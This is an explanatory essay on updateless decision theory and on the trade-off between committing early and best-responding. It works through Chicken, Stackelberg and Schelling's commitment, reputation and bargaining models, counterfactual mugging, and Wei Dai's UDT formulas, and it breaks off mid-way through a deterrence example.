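# Updateless decision theory and the trade-off between shaping opponents' incentives and best-responding to them

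## Commitment and best response in the game of Chicken

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice that matters mainly for agents whose behavior others can predict. An agent that follows it uses its initial probabilities to choose the complete plan of action with the best expected results, then keeps to that plan whatever it later learns. Under more familiar theories, the agent learns what it can, updates its probabilities, and picks whichever action then looks best.

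The difference matters a great deal when agents interact. If others can foresee what an agent will do, they will adapt to it, so the agent can gain by committing early and letting them adjust. But it can also lose badly, because it gives up the chance to learn what they are doing and respond. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all studied this trade-off, and many of them explain it with a two-player game called Chicken.

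### The game and its payoffs

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight at each other on a narrow road. Each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. For each driver, the best outcome is to dare while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. A player's payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. The table lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

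| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

These numbers follow *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, which uses Chicken to study an agent facing someone who can predict it. The paper allows the loss from mutual swerving to be anything between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is a convenient value in the middle. The best possible payoff is 0. The sizes of the numbers matter because they determine which risks a driver will accept. But standard game theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, attaches no meaning to comparisons between one player's numbers and another's, so the table does not show that a crash hurts Alice exactly as much as it hurts Bob.

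A driver can weigh risks using expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities. Suppose Alice has to choose without seeing what Bob does, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that he dares. Daring then has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Swerving has 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.55, so she swerves. If she put the chance at 1 in 20, daring would have an expected utility of −0.5 and swerving −0.525, so she would slightly prefer to dare. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking some piece of information into account. Here, a fairly small change in Alice's prior about Bob reverses her choice.

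A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff when the others' actions are held fixed. If Bob swerves, Alice's best response is to dare, which gives her 0 instead of −0.5. If Bob dares, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −10. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is best-responding to the others, so no one could do better by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver picks at random and dares with probability 1/19. On average, each then gets about −0.53, and they crash once in 361 games. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could gain by daring instead.

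According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equilibrium concept loses much of its appeal in games with several equilibria, because it no longer gives the players an obvious answer. In Chicken, Alice prefers the equilibrium in which Bob swerves, and Bob prefers the one in which Alice does. If each acts on that preference, neither swerves and they crash.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the crash to any other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement, because the crash is the worst outcome for both drivers. Moving between the other three cells never is, because whatever one driver gains, the other loses.

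### What a predictor does to a good policy

Now suppose Alice sees Bob's move before she makes her own. She needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. (Game theorists usually call this a "strategy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as a "program of play".) She might see Bob swerve or dare, and she has two possible actions in each case, so she has four possible policies.

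If Bob picks his move without considering Alice's policy, she should dare if he swerves and swerve if he dares. No other policy gets her a higher payoff, whatever he does.

Suppose instead that Bob is a predictor, an agent that forecasts another's policy better than chance and acts on the forecast. In the model that Macé and colleagues use, the predictor is never wrong and best-responds to the policy he foresees. Bob still moves first in time, but before he moves he works out what Alice would do if he swerved and what she would do if he dared, and he chooses accordingly.

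| Alice's policy | Bob's payoff if he swerves | Bob's payoff if he dares | Bob's choice | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −0.5 | 0 | Dare | −1 |
| Best-respond: dare if he swerves, swerve if he dares | −1 | 0 | Dare | −1 |
| Copy him: swerve if he swerves, dare if he dares | −0.5 | −10 | Swerve | −0.5 |
| Always dare | −1 | −10 | Swerve | 0 |

No policy beat best-responding when Bob's move was fixed, but now it ties for last place. Bob knows Alice will swerve if he dares, so he dares and she gets −1. If Alice dares whatever he does, Bob must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for daring. He swerves, and she gets 0, the best result in the game.

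Macé and colleagues write the expected utility of a policy σ as U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and weights each outcome's utility by the probability that σ leads to it. With a perfect predictor, every policy leads to one outcome for certain, so the last column of the table already gives the expected utilities. If Alice is less certain about Bob, the probabilities have to come from her prior.

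The winning policy is odd because Alice's good result depends on what she would do in a situation that does not occur. Under this policy, she would dare even if Bob dared, and get −10 instead of the −1 she could have had by swerving. She never has to do this, because Bob foresees it and swerves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes between settling on a whole plan at the start and choosing the best option at each point as it arrives. It cites a theorem by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, according to which the two methods lead to the same choices as long as players remember their own past moves. This equivalence takes the other players' behavior as given. It fails against a predictor because Alice's plan affects which situation she will meet, and the best plan contains an action that she would reject if she considered it only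 once she was in that situation.

A perfect predictor is an extreme case, and errors in prediction matter when a crash is this bad. Suppose Bob correctly tells whether Alice always dares or best-responds with probability q, and acts on each forecast as if it were certain. Always daring gives Alice −10(1 − q), because she crashes whenever he predicts that she will give way. Best-responding gives her −q, because she loses 1 when he identifies her correctly and nothing when he mistakes her for an always-daring driver and swerves. Always daring is therefore better for Alice only if q is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Bob also risks a crash, so daring is better for him than swerving only if he is more than 90 percent sure that Alice will give way.

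### Commitment, and what happens when both drivers commit

Few drivers can count on an opponent who reads their policy directly. They can try to reveal it through a commitment, which is a restriction an agent places on its own later choices. The usual example is a driver who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. According to Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment must be observable and irreversible to work, and it turns a one-stage game into a two-stage game. Alice chooses first, then Bob sees her choice and picks his best response.

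Whether Alice's commitment works depends on whether Bob knows about it, more than on who decides first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plans months before the other, but if neither knows what the other has decided, game theorists treat their choices as simultaneous. Similarly, if Alice throws her wheel out on a dark night and Bob does not notice, she loses the ability to swerve and gains nothing.

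In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments, so an agent can commit without any hardware by resolving to make all its future choices by updateless decision theory. DiGiovanni describes agents that use credible commitments to shape each other's incentives before they bargain. An agent shapes incentives, in this sense, when it chooses a policy for its effect on what others choose once they know or predict that policy. Alice does this when she makes sure Bob knows that she will dare.

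But Bob can also throw out his steering wheel. If both drivers commit to daring, both get −10, the worst result in the table. Each commitment would have worked against an opponent who could still respond, but now neither driver can. Later writers use the term "commitment race" for the rush to commit first.

The same crash can happen without any physical commitment if both drivers reason as though they were moving first. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, describes two similar-sounding tests for a choice. A strategy X passes the standard test if it does at least as well as any alternative against the opponent's best reply to X. Daring passes because the best reply to it is swerving, and against a swerving driver daring gets 0 while swerving gets −0.5. Swerving also passes because the best reply to it is daring, and against a daring driver it is far better to swerve. The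 other test, which Gibbard calls silly, compares strategies by how each does against the opponent's best reply to it. Daring then scores 0 because the opponent would swerve, and swerving scores −1 because the opponent would dare, so only daring passes. If both drivers apply this test, they crash.

Yet the silly test is how Alice ranked her policies against a perfect predictor, where it gave the right answer. Gibbard explains this by distinguishing two readings of "if I dare, Bob expects me to dare." He imagines someone slow but reliable at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and must state the total to collect. This person can sensibly think, "If I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130," since their conclusions are always right. But it would be foolish to write down $130 to get the extra $5, because writing it would not change the total.

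Likewise, Alice may be sure that Bob will have anticipated whatever a rational driver does, but it does not follow that if she were to drive straight, he would have expected it. If the rational choice was to swerve, she would have taken him by surprise. Gibbard grants that a driver could reasonably drive straight if she had good reason to believe her opponent would have expected it. Whether Alice is right to treat herself as moving first therefore depends on how Bob makes his forecast. She is right if he has in effect read her policy, because a different policy would have produced a different forecast, but not if he has only a general theory of how sensible drivers behave.

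### The trade-off

If Alice lets her action depend on Bob's, she avoids the crash, but Bob can then choose his action to influence hers.

This problem does not arise with things that have no plans. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to kick a rock down a hill you need to consider only physical facts such as its weight and the slope, whereas a person you want to kick down the hill will try to anticipate you. Similarly, a driver loses nothing by always steering around fallen trees, but Bob might take advantage of a driver who always swerves for him.

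Once Alice has seen Bob dare, the two best-known theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, both favor swerving, for −1 instead of −10. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each action by what it would bring about, while an agent that follows evidential decision theory judges each action by what it could expect to happen, given that it takes that action. The theories can disagree if Bob predicts Alice's move and she has to act without seeing his. An evidential Alice treats her own daring as a sign that Bob foresaw it and swerved, so she dares. A causal Alice reasons that Bob's move is already settled, so she decides based on how likely she thinks it is that he dared. If Bob knows that Alice follows either theory and will see his move before she acts, he will dare and she will lose 1, whereas a driver he knew to be committed would have lost nothing.

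## When commitment pays: results from economics, 1934 to 2008

### Leaders, followers and self-binding

In a 1934 book on markets with few sellers, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg worked out the gain from moving first. In his model, a leader sets its policy, then a follower sees it and best-responds.

Suppose two firms sell the same mineral water, which costs them nothing to produce, and the price equals 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If they choose their quantities at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium has each firm selling 4 units at a price of 4 and earning 16. If one firm goes first, it does best to sell 6 units. The follower's best response is 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

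The leader is not best-responding to the follower's output. If the follower sells 3 units, the leader would earn the most by selling 4.5, which would bring in 20.25 instead of 18. But a follower that expected the leader to sell 4.5 would sell more than 3. The leader gives up 2.25 to keep the follower's output at 3.

This is a good trade in a wide range of games. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) covers finite two-player games in which the leader can also commit to choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In almost all such games, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. The result assumes that the follower sees the commitment and best-responds to it, and most of the later literature is about what happens when one of those assumptions fails.

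Stackelberg assumed that one firm moves first. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked how a bargainer without such an advantage could create one. He answered that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

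In one of the essay's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows this, he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he won't go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller could weaken this commitment by paying the third party to cancel it. The seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet.

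Sometimes committing to a single action is not enough. Schelling describes a game in which one player, North, is about to make a change that helps North and hurts the other player, East. East could respond in a way that hurts both of them. If East commits unconditionally either to that response or to leaving things alone, North goes ahead. East can stop North only by committing to a conditional policy of doing the harmful thing if North makes the change and leaving things alone otherwise.

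### Threats that nobody would carry out

The weakness of East's rule is that the harmful response does East no good once North has made the change. Schelling saw this and concluded that such a threat fails unless the person making it can arrange to have a reason to carry it out when the time comes.

Reinhard Selten, another German economist, turned the point into a formal test in work published in 1965 and 1975. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point where the players know everything that has happened so far. The test also covers points that the players never reach.

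In one version of Chicken, Bob moves first and Alice sees his move. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, Alice plans to dare whatever Bob does, and Bob swerves. But the plan fails Selten's test, because if Bob did dare, Alice would do better to swerve. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, Bob dares and Alice swerves.

Throwing out the steering wheel passes the test because it changes the game. Alice can no longer swerve after Bob dares, so her plan doesn't require her to act irrationally. If she only announces that she won't swerve, she still can, so Bob ignores the announcement. The test assumes that Bob works out what Alice will do from her incentives at each point. Against a predictor who reads her policy directly, the rejected plan can still be her best one.

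Selten himself found a case in which the test gives a strange answer, the "chain store paradox" of 1978. Wolitzky (2024) describes it in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, lecture notes for a course at MIT. A store faces possible competitors one at a time. Each can enter the market or stay out, and if it enters, the store can fight or accommodate it. A fight costs both sides 1. Accommodation gives the store 0 and the entrant a profit. If the competitor stays out, the store earns more than 1, so the store would come out ahead from one fight if it scared off the next competitor.

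If everyone reasons backward from the end, every competitor enters and the store always accommodates. The store has no reason to fight the last competitor, since there is nobody left to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened before, so fighting the second-to-last one is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But suppose there are 1,000 competitors, and the first 100 have all entered and met a fight. By backward reasoning, number 101 should still enter, even though the prediction that the store will accommodate has just failed 100 times in a row.

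In 1982, Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts proposed a solution that adds a small probability that the store is a "tough type" that always fights. Even a normal store then has a reason to fight early on, because fighting makes it look tough. In equilibrium, competitors stay out until a certain number of rounds remain, and that number does not grow with the length of the game.

### When the follower might misread the leader

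In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of a commitment can eliminate the first mover's advantage.

A simplified version of the mineral water market shows why. The leader chooses 6 or 4 units, and the follower chooses 3 or 4. The leader's earnings come first in each cell.

| | Follower sells 3 | Follower sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
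| **Leader sells 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| **Leader sells 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

Whatever quantity the follower sells, the leader earns more by selling 4 than by selling 6. But if the leader could commit to 6 in full view, the follower would sell 3 and the leader would earn 18 instead of 16. Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's quantity 1 percent of the time, and neither firm randomizes. If the leader were selling 6 in equilibrium, the follower would expect this, treat a reading of "4" as an error, and sell 3 anyway. The leader could then switch to 4 without affecting the follower and earn about 20, so this is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, both firms sell 4, and the follower would dismiss a reading of "6" as an error.

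The noise undermines commitment through the follower's prior. If the follower is already certain what the leader will do, it ignores noisy evidence about it. The leader then cannot influence the follower, so it has no reason to give up its own best response.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original leader's outcome when the noise is small. In the mineral water example, the leader sells 6 units 99 percent of the time and 4 units the rest. When the follower reads "6", it sells 3. When it reads "4", the leader is equally likely to have really sold 4 or to have sold 6 and been misread, so the follower does equally well either way, and it sells 3 about 49 percent of the time. That is just enough to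 make the leader indifferent between its two quantities. The leader earns about 17.97, almost the full 18. Because the leader now and then really does sell 4, the follower has to take its readings seriously.

So the noisy game has one equilibrium in which commitment works and another in which it is worthless, and the next question was which one players would reach. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, ran the game through a wide range of models of learning and evolution. Most of them allowed the equilibrium with no advantage, and often it was the only one they selected. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment that varied how reliably the second mover learned of the first mover's choice, and its experienced players did not bear out Bagwell's prediction. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision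 of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that if the follower can pay for a clearer view of the leader's action, there is a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

In Chicken, noise does not remove the outcome Alice wants, in which she drives straight and Bob swerves, because that is already an equilibrium when they move at the same time. But noise brings back the opposite outcome, which her commitment would rule out if visibility were perfect. If Bob is certain that Alice will swerve, he will blame bad visibility for any sign that she is driving straight and will drive straight himself, so Alice does better to swerve.

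### Building a reputation against a series of opponents

An agent with no visible way to commit may still be able to teach others what to expect. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived player who meets an endless series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, cares only about that round, and has seen all earlier rounds. The opponents give some positive prior probability, which can be tiny, to the long-lived player being a commitment type, which always takes the action that this player would most like to commit to. They may also give some probability to other unusual types. Levine and Fudenberg proved that if the long-lived player is patient enough, its average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to what it would get by committing openly.

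The proof relies on a bound on how often the opponents can be wrong. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a new driver each round, with both moving at once, and always dares. A driver dares against her only if he thinks the chance that she will dare is 1/19 or less. By Bayes' rule, after she dares, the next driver's belief that she is the committed type equals the previous driver's belief divided by the probability he gave to her daring. So each time a driver dares against her, the belief grows at least 19-fold. It can never exceed 1, so this can happen only a few times.

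| Prior chance that Alice always dares | After one crash | After two | After three | Most crashes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 19% | | | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 0.19% | at least 3.6% | at least 69% | 3 |

Once the belief passes 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, every later driver swerves. In general, if the prior is μ and an opponent best-responds to the commitment whenever he gives it a probability above q, opponents fail to best-respond to it in at most log μ / log q rounds. If the prior were a hundred times smaller, Alice would have only two more crashes.

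Whether the crashes are worth it depends on her patience. Let δ be her discount factor: a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. In the worst case all the crashes come first, and k of them give her an average payoff of −10(1 − δᵏ). With three crashes and δ = 0.99, that is about −0.3, much better than the −1 she would get by giving way to a daring driver every round. With δ = 0.9 it is about −2.7, and she would do better to give way. With three crashes, she breaks even when δ is about 0.965.

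As Wolitzky points out, the drivers only need to expect that Alice won't swerve, not believe that she can't. An Alice who is free to swerve can therefore benefit too. She can copy the committed type, so no equilibrium can leave her with less than copying would earn. But the drivers' priors must include a type that is useful to copy. If the only alternative they consider is an Alice who always swerves, copying that type doesn't help her.

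Levine and Fudenberg's full result also depends on opponents learning what the long-lived player would do. In some games, opponents can avoid finding out. A shop, for example, cannot prove the quality of its goods to customers who never buy, and Levine and Fudenberg weaken their result for games of this kind. They also assume that opponents have long memories, although *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) identifies a class of games in which short ones are enough. Finally, the game has to last long enough for opponents to learn. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that the players' own actions can end early, which may happen before opponents have learned. This is a serious problem in Chicken, where a driver might have to survive several crashes before opponents learn that she won't swerve.

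The most important assumption for strategic rivals is that each opponent plays only once. An opponent who plays repeatedly can worry about how the other player will react if he gives way. In Wolitzky's example, the opponent suspects that the other player will take the committed action only until he best-responds to it, and will then punish him. Repeating the committed action cannot disprove this suspicion, because the punishment would begin only after the opponent changed his behavior. If both players play repeatedly and want a reputation, the commitments they want usually conflict, and they cannot both get the leader's payoff.

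### When both sides can commit

Schelling had already described how commitment can go wrong. He imagined a society in which everyone treats any offer made with the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When people bargain face to face, whoever makes such an offer first wins. But if they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author as soon as he signs it, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible demands. Schelling thought the risk of such a stalemate would discourage people from committing.

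Vincent Crawford gave the first formal version of Schelling's theory in 1982. In his model, two bargainers each announce a demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each either stands firm or backs down at a cost. Each learns their own cost of backing down only after making a demand, and does not learn the other's. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that if a high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some possibility of disagreement. Disagreement is possible even when commitments are usually weak because a bargainer who will probably be able to back down risks little by making a greedy demand. Both are tempted to make one, and occasionally neither can back down.

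In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) instead make each bargainer unsure whether the other is obstinate. An obstinate bargainer, who always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less, is rare. But a rational bargainer can pretend to be obstinate, and one who drops the pretense ends up conceding. Two rational bargainers therefore both hold out, each hoping the other will give in first, while delay reduces the value of a deal.

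Suppose the obstinate types on each side demand three-quarters of a pie, and both players discount the future at rate r. A player who gives in now gets a quarter. If she waits, she loses r × 1/4 per unit of time, but gains an extra half of the pie if the other side gives in. She is indifferent between the two only if the other side gives in at a rate λ such that λ × 1/2 = r × 1/4, or λ = r/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, giving in at once is as good for a rational player as giving in at any later time, so each expects only a quarter. More than half the pie's value is lost to delay, however small the chance of obstinacy.

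The side that is more likely to be obstinate has the advantage, as does the more patient side. A larger demand weakens whoever makes it. The waste also depends on what kinds of obstinate people the players can imitate. When the model includes a rich range of them, from modest to greedy, and the chance of obstinacy goes to zero, delay disappears and the players divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so a player with half the other's rate gets two-thirds. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by adding obstinate bargainers, and the subjects imitated them.

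Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed that bargainers can end up in conflict even when neither is uncertain about the other's character or costs. In their 2008 model and its companion (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2007, *Disagreement and Authority*), both bargainers are rational, and each knows this and the size of the surplus. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stay flexible or pay a small cost c to commit to a demand. If only one commits, that bargainer gets the demand and the other gets the rest. If both stay flexible, they split the surplus in some default way. If their commitments clash, they get nothing.

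Nobody in this model commits to a moderate share, such as 60 percent. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the reason. Suppose the default split is equal and bargainers care only about their average share. Committing to half or less is never worth the cost, because staying flexible does better. So any commitment an opponent makes will be to more than half, and it will clash with any commitment of one's own that is worth making. Committing to 80 percent is then worse than a gamble with an 80 percent chance of committing to everything and a 20 percent chance of staying flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the commitment yields 0.8 on average and the gamble 0.9, before costs. Against a committed opponent, the commitment always clashes, while the gamble sometimes avoids a clash. The same argument rules out every other demand between half and the whole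 surplus.

In two of the remaining equilibria, one player commits to taking everything and the other gives way. In the third, both randomize. With an equal default split, each commits with probability 1 − 2c. If committing costs 1 percent of the surplus, each player commits 98 percent of the time, they clash about 96 percent of the time, and each gets an average of 1 percent of the surplus, compared with 50 percent under the default split. The risk of stalemate, which Schelling hoped would discourage commitment, deters each player only 2 percent of the time.

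Clashes are even harder to avoid when commitments are less reliable. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability q and otherwise leaves the player flexible. When commitments were certain to work, there were lopsided equilibria in which one player tried for everything and the other gave way. These disappear if making an attempt reduces a player's payoff by a small enough amount. A player who expects the other to try for everything now tries too, because the other's attempt might fail, and being committed is then an advantage. Both players always try, so they clash with probability q², or 81 percent of the time if q is 0.9.

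Players can do better when commitments are very weak or when they bargain repeatedly. Tatur found in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero, outcomes approach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for an efficient compromise. In Pei's own model, the same two players bargain repeatedly, and the last division they agreed on becomes the default for the next round. Giving way therefore sets a precedent that the other side can exploit, so each player has more reason to resist and more to gain by demanding everything. But Pei proves that if the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every round. The players may not reach one of these equilibria, because they can also coordinate on much more wasteful behavior.

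## Choosing policies before observing: updateless decision theory from 2009

### Plans that an agent has reason to drop

Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works because it removes the option to swerve. Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent could keep the wheel and still carry out its plan, even at a point where it would do better to abandon the plan.

The standard example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert with no money on you. A driver who is good at reading people offers to take you to town if you will pay $1,000 once you get there, but you can't sign an enforceable contract. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing, because you have already had the ride. But if the driver can see that you won't pay, he will leave you behind.

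*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of agent that would handle this differently. A naive agent plans to pay but would change its mind in town and keep the money, so the driver leaves it in the desert. A sophisticated agent, an idea from the economist Robert Strotz, predicts what its later selves will choose and plans around them. It knows it would keep the money, so it looks for a way to bind itself, and if it finds none, it stays in the desert too. Selten's test for equilibria assumes that players reason like this. A resolute agent, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's term, updates its beliefs but carries out the plan it chose earlier, so it pays and gets home.

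Defenders of sophisticated choice can point out that nothing you do in town affects whether you got the ride. Defenders of resolute choice, such as McClennen, can answer that resolute agents get more rides without paying for contracts.

The philosopher David Gauthier also defended keeping to plans, but with a limit. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, provided people can recognize it in one another better than chance. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to carry out a plan if you now expect to do better by finishing it than you would have done by never adopting it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being stuck in the desert. But suppose Alice plans to dare whatever Bob does, and Bob dares anyway. Her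 plan fails the test, because sticking to it gets her −10, and without it she would have swerved and got −1. So Gauthier's test supports keeping promises, but not carrying out the threat that wins at Chicken.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a harder case on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Omega, an imaginary being that is completely honest and very good at predicting people, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $1,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. (Nesov's prize was $10,000, but the smaller one works the same way.)

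| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$1,000 | −$100 | +$450 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450, but after the toss, paying just loses $100. This conflict can arise even if Omega's forecasts are imperfect. If they are right with probability q, the policy of paying is better than refusing by 500(2q − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive whenever q is above 55 percent.

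If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if you refused, much like Schelling's house buyer. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. That is also a problem for resolute choice, because you never made a plan to keep. Under Gauthier's test, you should refuse even if you had made one.

An updateless agent pays anyway, because it compares policies from a point of view before the toss, whether or not it was thinking about Omega then. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes updatelessness, which concerns this point of view, from resoluteness, which concerns an agent's relation to an earlier plan.

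LessWrong's reference page on *Counterfactual Mugging* notes another difference between the mugging and the hitchhiker's case. The hitchhiker benefits from his policy of paying in the same course of events in which he pays. In the mugging, one version of you pays so that another version can collect in a course of events that didn't happen. This is why many people who would pay the driver refuse to pay Omega.

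One attempt to persuade them makes the mugging symmetric. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $1,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Someone who would always pay gains $900 for certain, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing. This doesn't quite prove the case for updatelessness, because an agent that knows it would decide the same way on heads and tails can treat paying now as evidence that it would have paid on the other result, which gives it an ordinary reason to pay.

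The researcher Scott Garrabrant prefers an example without a trickster. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to another player. She then states her probability p that the card is high, and you lose p² dollars. Showing a low card saves you money, since p drops to zero. But if she knows that you always show low cards, she will conclude that any hidden card is high, and you will lose a dollar whenever your card is high. That policy costs you 50 cents on average. If you never show your card, she says one-half every time and you lose only 25 cents. To get this better average, you must hide a low card even though showing it would save you 25 cents. The example only requires the other player to understand your policy.

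### Wei Dai's two formulas

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published five months after Nesov's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) proposed a general rule under which an agent pays Omega. The rule became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's reference page on *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's desires at one time conflict with its desires at another.

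Dai models the agent as a computer program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs the agent as one of its parts. Since the agent may not know which program its world is, it considers a list of candidates. A history E is a full record of what happens when these programs run, and U(E) is the utility the agent assigns to that history.

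McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the rule precisely. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that history E occurs if the agent returns Y on receiving X. Under the original version, UDT 1.0, an agent that receives X returns the output Y with the highest value of

Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all histories E.

This resembles ordinary expected utility, except that the agent never rules out histories that conflict with what it has seen. After seeing tails, an ordinary agent sets the probability of heads to zero, but an agent following Dai's rule still gives the heads histories a weight of one-half. Its output affects what happens in those histories, because Omega's forecast depends on what the agent would do on seeing tails. Paying therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450, and refusing has an expected utility of 0.

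An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an agent that predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls and is scored on accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of the remaining balls that are red, so the agent says 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers. The two approaches differ only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in histories where it observes something else.

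Dai called the function M the agent's "mathematical intuition". M has to cover uncertainty about mathematics as well as about coin flips, but Dai left open where it would come from. That gap later led to counterfactual muggings decided by a digit of pi and to a proposal called UDT 2.

In February 2010, Dai published UDT 1.1, which corrects a problem that arises when two instances of one agent have to coordinate. Suppose someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees only its own number and must choose A or B. They earn $20 between them if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. Both care only about the total.

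Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 looks for the best response to seeing "1". The best response depends on what copy 2 does. Copy 1 has no more reason to expect A than B from copy 2, so each letter has an expected value of $10. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. They could earn the $20 if M were written to predict that copy 2 chooses B, but then whoever wrote M would have solved the problem for them.

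Under UDT 1.1, each copy sets its number aside and compares complete policies. A policy f assigns an output to every possible input, and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value of

Σ M(f, E) U(E),

and then returns f*(X). Here there are four policies, and two of them earn $20: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". The copies still have to break a tie, but now they are breaking the same tie in the same way. Both settle on "A on 1, B on 2", and only then does each look at its number.

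Alice's comparison of her four policies in Chicken was a calculation of this kind.

### Deterrence without a steering wheel

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson asked Dai and others about a simple game. Player A decides whether to cheat player B, who can then punish A, though doing so also leaves B worse off. B would like to be committed to punishing before the game starts, but would rather not punish once A has cheated.

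For example, suppose A and B both get 0 if A is honest. If A cheats and B doesn't punish, A gets 2 and B gets −2. If A cheats and B punishes, A gets −1 and B gets −3. Once A has cheated, an updateful B prefers −2 to −3 and doesn't punish. If A can foresee this, A cheats.

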